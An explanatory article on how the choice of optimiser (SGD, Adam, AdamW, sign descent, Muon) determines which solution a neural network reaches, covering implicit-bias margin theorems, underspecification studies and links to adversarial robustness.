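# How the choice of optimiser shapes the generalisation and robustness of neural networks, and why this matters for safety

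## Why fitting the training data does not settle which network you get

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a neural network's weights during training. Engineers mostly choose one for its speed, but the choice also affects which network training produces, because many different networks can fit the same training data. Two networks with the same score on a standard test can differ in how easily a small change to the input causes an error, and in how they behave on inputs unlike any in their training data. These differences matter to anyone who has to rely on a trained network outside the laboratory, so the choice of optimiser is relevant to AI safety.

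A neural network is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, passes it through layers of simple operations and gives an output, such as a label. The weights are the adjustable numbers in those operations. Training starts with random weights and runs the network on examples whose correct answers are already known. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction to the gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training repeats such steps many thousands of times. The solution is the set of weights that training ends with.

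Many different settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data equally well. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Matching n labels exactly means solving n equations in d unknowns, the weights. When d is larger than n, there are in general infinitely many exact solutions. Having more weights than training examples is called overparameterisation.

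The loss of a deep network is also non-convex. It has many separate valleys, so two downhill paths from the same starting point can end in different places. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, contrast this with convex, bowl-shaped problems, where they describe the optimiser as affecting only how fast training reaches the solution. Overparameterised linear models are an exception. Their loss is convex, but many different parameter settings minimise it, and which one training reaches depends on the path the optimiser takes.

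Comparing the number of weights with the number of examples works less well for large language models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a largest model with 1.6 trillion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens (pieces of words), or about twenty tokens per weight. By this simple count, such a model has no surplus of weights during its main training run. Fine-tuning, which is later training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, often brings the surplus back, with a few thousand examples for billions of weights.

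### Networks that fit random labels

Generalisation is performance on new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. One traditional explanation of why networks generalise was that they, or the methods used to train them, are too restricted to fit data with no real pattern, so a good fit is evidence that a pattern exists. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks on the relabelled data without changing the optimiser or its settings.

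A small version of the Inception architecture, with 1.65 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels, but scored only 9.78% on the test photographs, about what guessing would give. Trained on the true labels, with nothing added to discourage memorisation, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test. It could still fit the training data when random noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and 91.18% with two standard methods of discouraging memorisation in place. One exception was AlexNet, an older architecture, which failed to converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when the experimenters penalised large weights.

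Zhang and colleagues also proved that very modest networks have this capacity. A network with two layers and 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The construction is short:

- Use d weights to project every example onto a line, so that the n examples land on n different points.
- Give each of n hidden units a threshold just below one of those points. A unit outputs zero for points below its threshold and the distance above it otherwise.
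- Go along the line from the lowest point. It activates one unit, the next point activates two, and so on, so one can choose the n output weights in turn, each repairing the error at the next point without disturbing the earlier ones.

For the cropped CIFAR-10 photographs, which hold 2,352 numbers each, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network had.

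A network that can memorise random labels can also fit the correct labels of the training photographs while misclassifying everything in the test set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that the functions training can reach do not form a simple class, even "in the effective sense", yet the networks do well on natural data. Something other than the fit must therefore keep training away from useless solutions, but the experiment by Zhang and colleagues does not isolate it. They used stochastic gradient descent throughout, and it produced both the network that generalised and the one that did not, so the difference between those two came from the labels. Architecture, data, starting weights and optimiser all remain possible explanations for why training on the correct labels avoids the useless solutions.

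### How each optimiser turns a gradient into a step

Write w for the weights, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that scales the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes g on a small random batch of examples and steps straight against it:

w ← w − ηg

It leaves the gradient as it is, so a weight with a gradient ten times larger moves ten times as far. Momentum keeps a running sum m of past gradients, which fades at a rate μ below 1, and steps along the sum:

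m ← μm + g, then w ← w − ηm

This smooths the gradient over time. Directions that persist from batch to batch build up speed, and directions that keep flipping cancel out.

Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ) correct for the averages starting at zero, t counts the steps, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical size. If two weights have steady gradients of 10 and 0.001, SGD moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by about η at each step. Kingma and Ba note that in common situations the ratio m̂/√v̂ is close to plus or minus 1.

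Sign descent takes that observation to its end and uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate:

w ← w − η sign(g)

Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component and ignores its size. Adam's formula reduces to the same rule, g/|g|, when β₁, β₂ and ε are set to zero. Theorists often study sign descent because Adam itself is hard to analyse.

AdamW changes how Adam shrinks the weights. Engineers often add to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights, which discourages large ones. Under SGD that penalty is equivalent to weight decay, multiplying every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that under Adam the two come apart. The penalty's gradient goes through the division by √v̂ along with everything else, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less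 than the rest. Their remedy takes the shrinking out of the gradient:

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − λw

AdamW rescales the gradient of the loss exactly as Adam does, but shrinks all weights at the same rate λ. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image-recognition experiments, this small change reduced test error by 15% in relative terms, with the same networks and data.

All the rules so far treat a network's weights as a long list of separate numbers. Muon, which dates from 2024, works on each layer's weights as the matrix they form. A matrix M factorises as USVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions and the diagonal of S holds the singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches each direction. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give the update as follows, with G for the gradient of the matrix W:

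M ← μM + G = USVᵀ, then W ← W − ηUVᵀ

Muon sets all the non-zero singular values of the update to 1. Momentum alone might produce an update with singular values 100 and 1, which would move the layer 100 times as far in one direction as in the other. Muon would move it equally far in both directions.

Computing the factorisation exactly at every step would take too much computation, so Muon approximates it with a polynomial in the matrix, aM + b(MMᵀ)M + c(MMᵀ)²M, which leaves U and V unchanged and turns each singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. *DeepSeek-V4* describes ten rounds. The first eight use a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which more than triples very small singular values each time and brings them near 1. The last two use a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5, which sum to 1, so a singular value of 1 stays at 1.

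A small example shows how the update rule alone can decide the solution. A linear model has two weights and one training example, with input (2, 1) and label 5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5 fits this example perfectly. SGD and sign descent both start from zero and take small steps to reduce the squared error. The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so SGD moves in that direction and ends at w = (2, 1). Sign descent changes both weights by equal amounts and ends at (5/3, 5/3). Both solutions have zero training loss, but for the new input (0, 3) the SGD model predicts 3 and the sign-descent model predicts 5. Which prediction is correct depends on where the label came from. An optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called its implicit bias.

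### What large models train with now

AdamW was the unchallenged default optimiser for nearly a decade, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, and it is still the default for much language-model training. Many of the largest open models now use Muon instead for their main training runs. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) lists several with published recipes, including GLM-4.5 (355 billion weights), Kimi K2 (1 trillion) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion). Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, finds Muon in most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, but Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra was trained with AdamW. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* therefore slightly overstates the change when it describes open frontier models of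 this type since 2025 as having adopted Muon over AdamW.

DeepSeek's engineers say they switched to Muon for faster convergence and better training stability. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* reports that Muon needs roughly half the gradient steps to reach the same loss. Muon is also easy to adopt, because PyTorch, the widely used deep-learning library, includes it with a setting that lets engineers reuse the learning rate they had tuned for AdamW.

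Such a model usually has more than one optimiser, though. DeepSeek-V4 uses Muon for most of its parts and AdamW for the layer that turns tokens into numbers, the layer that predicts the next token, and various small parameters. Recipes also differ on the router, the component that assigns tokens to sub-networks. Hernanz infers from the published exclusions that DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 use Muon for the router, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and MiMo-V2.6 use AdamW. The optimiser can also change during training, as it did for most of MiMo-V2.6's weight matrices, which switched from AdamW to a variant of Muon midway through.

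Practice can differ again in later stages of training. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that Muon's best learning rate in fine-tuning is about three times lower than AdamW's, and that the two have almost identical loss curves when each uses its best rate. A comparison that gave both the same rate would have measured the effect of poor tuning. There is little evidence about which optimisers companies use for closed models, and Dragutinović and colleagues mention only speculation that they use Muon.

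In his own experiment, Hernanz trained small language models, with 55 and 108 million active weights, from the same starting weights on the same batches, and varied only the optimiser. At the smaller size, inputs to the first router, which assigns tokens to sub-networks, had an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 under Muon and 0.07 under AdamW, where 1 means that all point the same way. This caused the busiest sub-network under Muon to receive four to seven times an equal share of tokens early in training. When he removed the shared direction during the first 3,000 steps, the overload disappeared but the loss changed by less than 0.003, so someone watching only the loss would hardly have noticed the overload. The models behind the published recipes have roughly 50 to 2,000 times as many active weights, and the effect may differ in them.

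### What a test score measures

The standard check on a trained network is a held-out test, in which engineers set aside a random part of the data before training, run the finished network on it and report the share of right answers. This score estimates how well the network generalises, on average, to new inputs of the kind the engineers collected, and the estimate is good if the test set is large.

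Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network receives in use and those it was trained on, caused for example by a new type of camera, a different hospital or snow on the road. The held-out test set contains no such inputs, so two networks can give the same outputs on the whole test set but different outputs on the new inputs.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network err. "Small" needs a measure, and researchers usually bound the perturbation δ in one of three norms:

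- The l∞ ball of radius r contains every δ that changes no single input number by more than r.
- The l2 ball contains every δ whose Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, is at most r.
- The l1 ball contains every δ whose absolute changes add up to at most r.

The choice of ball matters because different norms can rank the same perturbations differently. Take an image of 10,000 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives a perturbation with l2 length 1, l1 length 100 and l∞ length 0.01. Changing a single number by 1 gives length 1 in all three norms. The two perturbations are equally large in l2, but the first is 100 times larger in l1 and the second is 100 times larger in l∞. A network can be robust to one kind of perturbation, meaning that it keeps the right output, and weak against another, so a claim of robustness has little content unless it specifies the perturbation.

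A held-out test can barely detect this weakness, because it averages the network's errors at the test inputs, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst error anywhere in a ball around each input. These worst points can be so rare that random sampling almost never finds one, so a network with a perfect test score may still have an error next to every test input. Their rarity offers no protection when people profit from the network's mistakes and search for them, as spammers do when they rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through.

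### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) examined how much networks with equal test scores differ in practice in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different predictors with about the same held-out performance. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate that depends on β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a patient stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D give the same growth rate and fit the early case counts equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude. The pair that the fitting procedure finds depends on its starting value of D.

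D'Amour and colleagues ran a similar test on deep networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On the ordinary test, their average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs that deliberately differ from the training data. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated images.

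However, most of the loss of accuracy came from the shift itself. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, far more than the gap between a good copy and a bad one. The spread also depended on the kind of shift, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers made the images brighter. More data and a larger model did not remove the effect. Thirty copies of a bigger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, scored 86.2% on clean photographs with a spread of 0.09 points, and 46.2% with a spread of 1.9 points after a severe change of contrast.

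The language models diverged in how much they relied on associations between gender and occupation. The team trained BERT, a language model of that period, five times from scratch and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The fine-tuned copies matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then measured how strongly each copy associated occupations with women or men, and compared this with the real share of women in those jobs. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A copy's score on the similarity task would not have shown where in that range it fell.

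One of the pipelines in the study trains a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. Its main purpose is to help where doctors are scarce. Clinics in such places use whatever camera they own, so the network must routinely handle images from unfamiliar cameras. Ten copies that differed only in the random start of their fine-tuning varied more in accuracy on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally trustworthy probabilities for all four familiar camera types, but the trustworthiness of their probabilities differed clearly for the fifth. The test on the new camera type used only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but chance would not readily explain the difference in spread (p = 0.007).

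D'Amour and colleagues distinguish these cases from a failure that cannot be fixed by choosing better among solutions with equal scores. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were malignant. The ink was a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but not in the setting of interest. A network had to use it to get the best possible test score, so we would expect every well-trained copy to share the defect. Fixing it requires different data. An optimiser can help more when a sound solution and an unsound one get the same score on the available data.

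The study varied seeds and did not compare optimisers, though it lists step-size schedules among the choices made for convenience that can determine how a network behaves in use. Its results also show why research that does compare optimisers should train networks from several seeds with each one. If networks trained identically except for the seed differ by several points in accuracy on damaged images, an experimenter who trains one network with SGD and one with Adam cannot tell whether a difference between them comes from the optimiser or the seed.

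## What proofs about simple models say each optimiser prefers

Experiments on trained networks have to separate the effect of the optimiser from the effect of the random seed. For simple enough models, researchers can avoid this problem by proving where each optimiser ends up. Typically, among all the solutions that fit the training data perfectly, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights for the fit it achieves, as measured by a norm that depends on the optimiser. This is the exact form of implicit bias, which is called "implicit" because the loss contains no term that rewards small weights.

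### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows where gradient descent ends when a linear model with more weights than training examples is trained on squared error. The gradient of the error on one example is a multiple of that example's input, so every step moves the weights along a combination of the training inputs. If training starts from zero, the weights are therefore always a combination of the training inputs. Only one exact fit has this form, and it is the one with the smallest l2 norm. From any other starting point, gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to the start in l2 distance. The learning rate and batch size don't change where it ends, provided that training converges.

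Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. To define a member of the family, one picks a norm for measuring the length of a step, then always takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. Three norms give familiar rules:

- With the l2 norm, the best step points straight against the gradient, which is gradient descent.
- With the l∞ norm, only the largest change to any weight counts, so every weight may as well move by that full amount. This is sign descent.
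- With the l1 norm, the changes add up, so it is best to spend the whole step on the weight with the largest gradient. This is coordinate descent.

Under squared error, a method does not always find the exact fit with the smallest weights in its own norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give a counterexample with three weights, two training examples and a norm between l1 and l2. The endpoint depends on the learning rate, and even with infinitely small steps it is not the fit with the smallest norm. The relationship between a method's norm and its solution is much simpler for the losses that engineers use in classification.

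### Classification and the largest margin

A linear model with labels y of +1 and −1 predicts the sign of w·x, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The score of an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), shrinks as the score rises but never reaches zero. If some w classifies every training example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and training can always lower the loss further by scaling up w. The weights then grow without limit. The predicted class depends only on the direction of w, so the useful question is which direction w converges to.

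Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest l2 margin:

maximise over w: minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖₂

This ratio is the l2 distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. Gradient descent therefore ends up with the boundary that maximises this distance, which is the boundary that a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is designed to compute.

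This happens because the loss is exponential in shape. When scores are large, an example's influence on the weights is about e^(−score), so an example with score 10 has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with score 20. As the weights grow, the gaps between scores grow too, and soon only the examples closest to the boundary have any influence. After a long time, the weights are almost entirely a sum of contributions from those examples. The only separating direction that can be built this way is the one with the largest l2 margin.

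The theorem assumes separable data, a loss with an exponential tail, a gradient computed on the whole dataset and a sufficiently small fixed learning rate. Unlike the result for squared error, it holds for any starting weights. The model has no separate intercept. If one is added as an extra weight, it counts towards the norm, so the boundary gradient descent finds is no longer quite the support vector machine's.

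Soudry and colleagues also showed experimentally that the result is specific to gradient descent. They trained a linear classifier on two-dimensional data with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, approached the direction with the largest l2 margin. Adam also classified every training point correctly, but after two million passes over the data its weights still pointed in a different direction.

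Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to steepest descent in any norm. With the exponential loss, e^(−score), and small enough steps, the direction of the weights converges to one that maximises minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ) / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm that defines the method. Sign descent therefore maximises the l∞ margin, which divides by the largest absolute weight, and coordinate descent maximises the l1 margin, which divides by the sum of the absolute weights. Neither the starting weights nor the learning rate affects which margin is maximised.

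No single norm describes the solutions that AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, finds. AdaGrad divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that gradient's past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that on separable data this sum levels off, so gradients from early in training permanently affect the divisors. The final direction of the weights can therefore depend on their starting values and the learning rate.

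### From the size of the weights to robustness

For a linear model, the size of the weights determines how much an adversarial perturbation can achieve. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the output from w·x to w·x + w·δ, so the shift is w·δ whatever the input was. For a perturbation of size at most e, the largest possible shift depends on the norm:

- In l∞, an attacker changes every input number by e in the direction of its weight's sign. The shift is e times the sum of the absolute weights, or e‖w‖₁.
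- In l2, the best choice is to point δ along w, and the shift is e‖w‖₂.
- In l1, the attacker spends everything on the input with the largest weight. The shift is e‖w‖∞.

In each case the shift is at most e times the dual norm of the weights. For a perturbation measured in lp, the dual is lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l∞ are duals of each other and l2 is its own dual. An attack succeeds only if the shift cancels the score, so the smallest successful perturbation of an example has size y(w·x) divided by the dual norm of the weights. This quotient is a margin, named after the norm of the weights. The l∞ margin of sign descent is therefore the l1 distance to the boundary, and the l1 margin of coordinate descent is the l∞ distance.

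A linear model with one training example illustrates the trade-off. The input is x = (3, 1), the target is y = 10, the loss is squared error, and training starts at w = (0, 0). The gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1), so gradient descent moves in that direction and stops at (3, 1), where 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Sign descent with small steps raises both weights equally and stops at (2.5, 2.5). Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, which always has the larger gradient, and stops at (3.33, 0). With a single example, each method finds the exact fit that is smallest in its own norm. The last three columns of the table give each model's sensitivity, meaning the largest shift in the output per unit of perturbation.

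| Optimiser | Final weights | Output for (0, 1) | l2 sensitivity | l∞ sensitivity | l1 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 1 | 3.16 | 4 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 3.54 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (3.33, 0) | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

As in the earlier two-weight example, the models fit the training data exactly but disagree on a new input. Neither gradient descent nor sign descent is more robust in every sense. If an attacker lowers both inputs by 0.1, to (2.9, 0.9), the output of the gradient-descent model falls to 9.6 and that of the sign-descent model to 9.5. If the attacker can change the inputs by only 0.1 in total, the best move is to lower the first one. The outputs then fall to 9.7 and 9.75, so the sign-descent model is more robust to this attack. Each optimiser in the table has the lowest sensitivity to one kind of perturbation.

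Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, turned this observation into a general result for linear classifiers by combining the dual-norm argument, already known in robust optimisation, with the theorem by Gunasekar and colleagues. On separable data, an optimiser tends towards the classifier that withstands the largest perturbation of every training example, measured in the matching norm. Sign descent gives the greatest robustness to l1 perturbations, gradient descent to l2 and coordinate descent to l∞.

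They checked this on artificial data with more dimensions than examples, by attacking the trained classifiers and recording the largest perturbation each could withstand without an error. For each kind of attack, one of the optimisers found a maximally robust classifier. The gap between the optimisers widened as the number of dimensions per example grew, as one would expect, because having more weights per example leaves more exact fits to choose from.

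The widening gap matters most for l∞ perturbations, the kind researchers study most. Sign descent keeps the largest weight small, which it can do by using many weights of similar size. If a model has 10,000 inputs and every weight has size c, its l1 sensitivity is c but its l∞ sensitivity is 10,000c. Changing each input by 0.01 would shift the output by 100c. Coordinate descent, the matching optimiser for l∞, changes one weight at a time and is impractical for training a large network.

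There are two reasons not to use the result as a guide to choosing optimisers. First, Faghri and colleagues obtained the same classifiers without changing the optimiser, by adding to the loss a very small penalty on the l1, l2 or l∞ norm of the weights. An engineer who knows which perturbations to expect can therefore train for robustness to them directly, at least in a linear model. Second, the guarantee covers only robustness on the training examples, not accuracy or robustness on new inputs. Even on the training examples, the radius is the largest that the data allow, which may be very small.

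### Networks with several layers

The output of a deep network is not a weighted sum of its inputs, so the proofs usually rely on another property, homogeneity. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. A plain network of L layers is homogeneous if it has no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) and its units are ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. Scaling up all the weights of a homogeneous network changes the confidence of its predictions but not the predicted class, as in a linear classifier.

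In *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Lyu and Li (2019) showed that once the loss is low enough for every training example to be classified correctly, a slightly smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They defined the normalised margin as the smallest score divided by ‖w‖₂^L. They also showed that the direction of the weights can settle only at a KKT (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker) point of the problem of finding the weights with the smallest l2 norm that give every training example a score of at least 1. A full solution to that problem would also give the largest normalised margin.

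A KKT point satisfies the conditions that any best solution has to satisfy. In this problem there are three:

- Every training example has a score of at least 1.
- The weights are a sum of contributions from the examples. Each contribution points in the direction that raises that example's score fastest, multiplied by a number that is zero or positive.
- Examples with a score above 1 contribute nothing.

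Together they mean that, to first order, any small change that shortens the weights lowers the score of at least one of the closest examples below 1. In a linear model, a KKT point is always the best solution. A deep network can have many KKT points, and some may be only local optima or saddle points. Lyu and Li point out that one can easily construct cases where gradient descent ends at a point whose margin is not the largest.

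*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with one input, two ReLU units and four trainable numbers, whose output is ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂). The two training examples are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The only direction that meets the KKT conditions is (w₁, b₁, w₂, b₂) = (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which gives both examples a score of exactly 1. These weights are the sum of half of (1, 1, 0, 0), contributed by the example at x = 1, and half of (0, 0, −1, 1), contributed by the example at x = −1. The boundary is at x = 0, as far as it can be from both examples, so here the implicit bias leads to the most robust solution, but training approaches it very slowly.

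Lyu and Li showed that every direction the weights keep returning to is a KKT direction, but they did not prove that the direction converges to a single one. They also constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction keeps circling and never converges. In *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (2020), Ji and Telgarsky proved that the direction does converge for homogeneous networks built from the usual operations.

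These results for ReLU networks hold for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Lyu and Li also covered ordinary steps, but only for networks whose output varies smoothly with the weights, which excludes ReLU. Their proofs don't cover networks with bias terms, although in their experiments on handwritten digits the normalised margin of a convolutional network with bias terms also kept rising.

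A network's normalised margin measures its scores relative to the size of its weights. Unlike in the linear case, this margin does not equal the distance from an example to the decision boundary. For ReLU networks without bias terms, it gives only a lower bound on the l2 distance. Raising the margin raises this bound, but the true distance may not increase with it. The result for linear models therefore does not guarantee that training a deep network finds the most robust solution.

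### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Adam resembles sign descent, which suggests that it favours a large l∞ margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proves this for linear classifiers trained on separable data. The proof omits ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator, and assumes that gradients are computed on the whole dataset, β₁ is no larger than β₂, and every weight has a nonzero gradient at the start. It also assumes that the learning rate decays towards zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite.

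The result depends on removing ε. Earlier proofs that kept ε showed that Adam tends to the l2 margin, as gradient descent does. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so they eventually become much smaller than ε. From then on Adam divides every gradient by practically the same number, which makes it gradient descent with a large learning rate. Zhang, Zou and Cao argue that the analysis without ε is closer to practice, because ε is usually about 10⁻⁸ and so engineers seldom train for long enough to reach that stage.

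Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result from linear models to networks with several layers. They proved that the direction of Adam's weights converges to that of a KKT point of the l∞ margin problem, which has the same form as the problem above but measures the weights by the size of the largest one. For Muon, the measure is the largest spectral norm (largest singular value) among the network's weight matrices. This fits Muon's update, which has equal singular values and is therefore the steepest step under the spectral norm, just as the sign of the gradient is the steepest step under l∞.

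The theorem rests on a long list of assumptions:

- Training runs in continuous time, on the gradient of the whole dataset.
- The learning rate decays at a suitable speed. For a network with L = 2, it must fall faster than 1/√t, but the total distance it allows must still be infinite.
- The direction of the weights converges, and the margin does not shrink to zero. Gronich and Vardi assume this, because the theorem of Ji and Telgarsky does not cover Adam or Muon.
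- The network is homogeneous and smooth. Networks with squared ReLU units qualify, but networks with ordinary ReLU units do not unless one adds a further condition on how training behaves.
- Adam has no ε, its β₁ is no larger than β₂, and no weight has a zero gradient at the very start. Muon computes its singular values exactly, where the practical version approximates them.

Their experiments suggest that the pattern holds somewhat beyond these conditions. They trained two-layer networks to separate odd from even digits in 2,048 handwritten-digit images from MNIST, with ten random seeds per run. Gradient descent with steps of normalised length reached the largest l2 margin, Adam and sign descent with momentum reached the largest l∞ margins, and Muon reached the largest margin in the spectral norm. The same pattern held for ordinary ReLU networks, even though these runs appeared to violate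 the extra condition. Adam's l∞ margin was smaller than that of sign descent with momentum, as expected if Adam's bias towards this margin depends on how closely it approximates sign descent. To stay close to the theory, they used an ε of 10⁻²⁰ and trained until the loss was 10⁻⁸, so the experiment does not represent ordinary training.

The closest result for mixed recipes like DeepSeek-V4's is Gronich and Vardi's version of the theorem for Muon combined with plain Adam. The norm this combination favours is the larger of two quantities: the largest weight among the parameters that Adam trains, and the ratio of Adam's learning rate to Muon's times the largest singular value in the matrices that Muon trains. Doubling Muon's learning rate halves this ratio, so its matrices can have singular values twice as large without increasing the norm. In this setting, adjusting the two learning rates for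 speed also changes which solution training tends towards.

The implications of Muon's preference for robustness are less clear than in the linear case. The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. An l2 perturbation of size e can therefore change the output of a plain ReLU network by at most e times the product of the largest singular values of its layers. A large margin in the spectral norm thus guarantees a minimum l2 distance to the boundary. But the true distance is often much larger than this minimum, and the theorem guarantees only a KKT point and covers ReLU networks only under the extra condition. Gronich and Vardi list the consequences for adversarial robustness as an open question.

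AdamW needs separate treatment because it shrinks the weights at every step. Xie and Li proved in 2024, as Gronich and Vardi summarise their result, that AdamW tends to KKT points of a different problem, minimising the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed bound. The bound comes from the update rule. Adam's part of the step moves a weight by at most about η, while the decay shrinks it by λ|w|. The two balance when |w| = η/λ, so no weight's magnitude can stay much above that value. In a linear model, this caps the effect of an l1 perturbation of size e at about eη/λ. The theorem assumes that AdamW converges and, like the other results, leaves out ε.

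### Where practical training departs from the proofs

The margin theorems all describe the limit of infinitely long training, and for Adam the stopping time can determine which of two theorems applies. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) studied Adam with a small positive ε throughout training. At first the gradients are much larger than ε, so Adam behaves like sign descent and the classifier approaches the largest l∞ margin. Later the gradients fall below ε and Adam behaves like gradient descent, but the classifier hardly changes for a long time because the weight vector has already grown to a length of order log(1/ε). Turning it means moving the weights a comparable distance, which gradient descent does very slowly.

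If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the updates change character after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for ε = 10⁻⁸. The constant of proportionality is unknown. The number of steps until the classifier gets close to the largest l2 margin grows as a power of 1/ε (100 million here), but Fan and Szepesvári have not determined which power. If the learning rate falls as 1/t, the second stage takes a number of steps exponential in a power of 1/ε. For most practical purposes, a linear classifier trained with Adam therefore has the l∞ bias, even though it eventually converges to the l2 solution. The late change can improve or worsen predictions on new data, depending on the data.

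Many engineers add to the difficulty by stopping training when the loss begins to rise on a validation set, which is a set of examples held out from training. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that between the 50th and the 4,000th pass over the data, the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the share of wrong answers fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The growing weights made the remaining mistakes more confident, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Someone who watched only the validation loss would have stopped long before the implicit bias had taken full effect.

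Mini-batches can also change which margin Adam maximises. Baek, Song and Yun showed in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) that when Adam uses one example per step, there are datasets on which it tends to the maximum l2 margin instead of the maximum l∞ margin. On other datasets, it maximises a margin in a norm that depends on the data. This happens because Adam averages the squares of the gradients. Suppose a weight has a gradient of +3 on one example and −2 on another. On the full dataset, the average gradient is 0.5, and Adam divides it by its own size, which gives a step of η. If the examples come one at a time and both of Adam's running averages change slowly, the average gradient is still about 0.5, but the root of the average square is about 2.5, so the step is only about 0.2η. The update no longer resembles the sign of the full gradient. Sign descent with momentum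 keeps its l∞ bias at any batch size, so it can be a poor approximation of Adam when batches are small.

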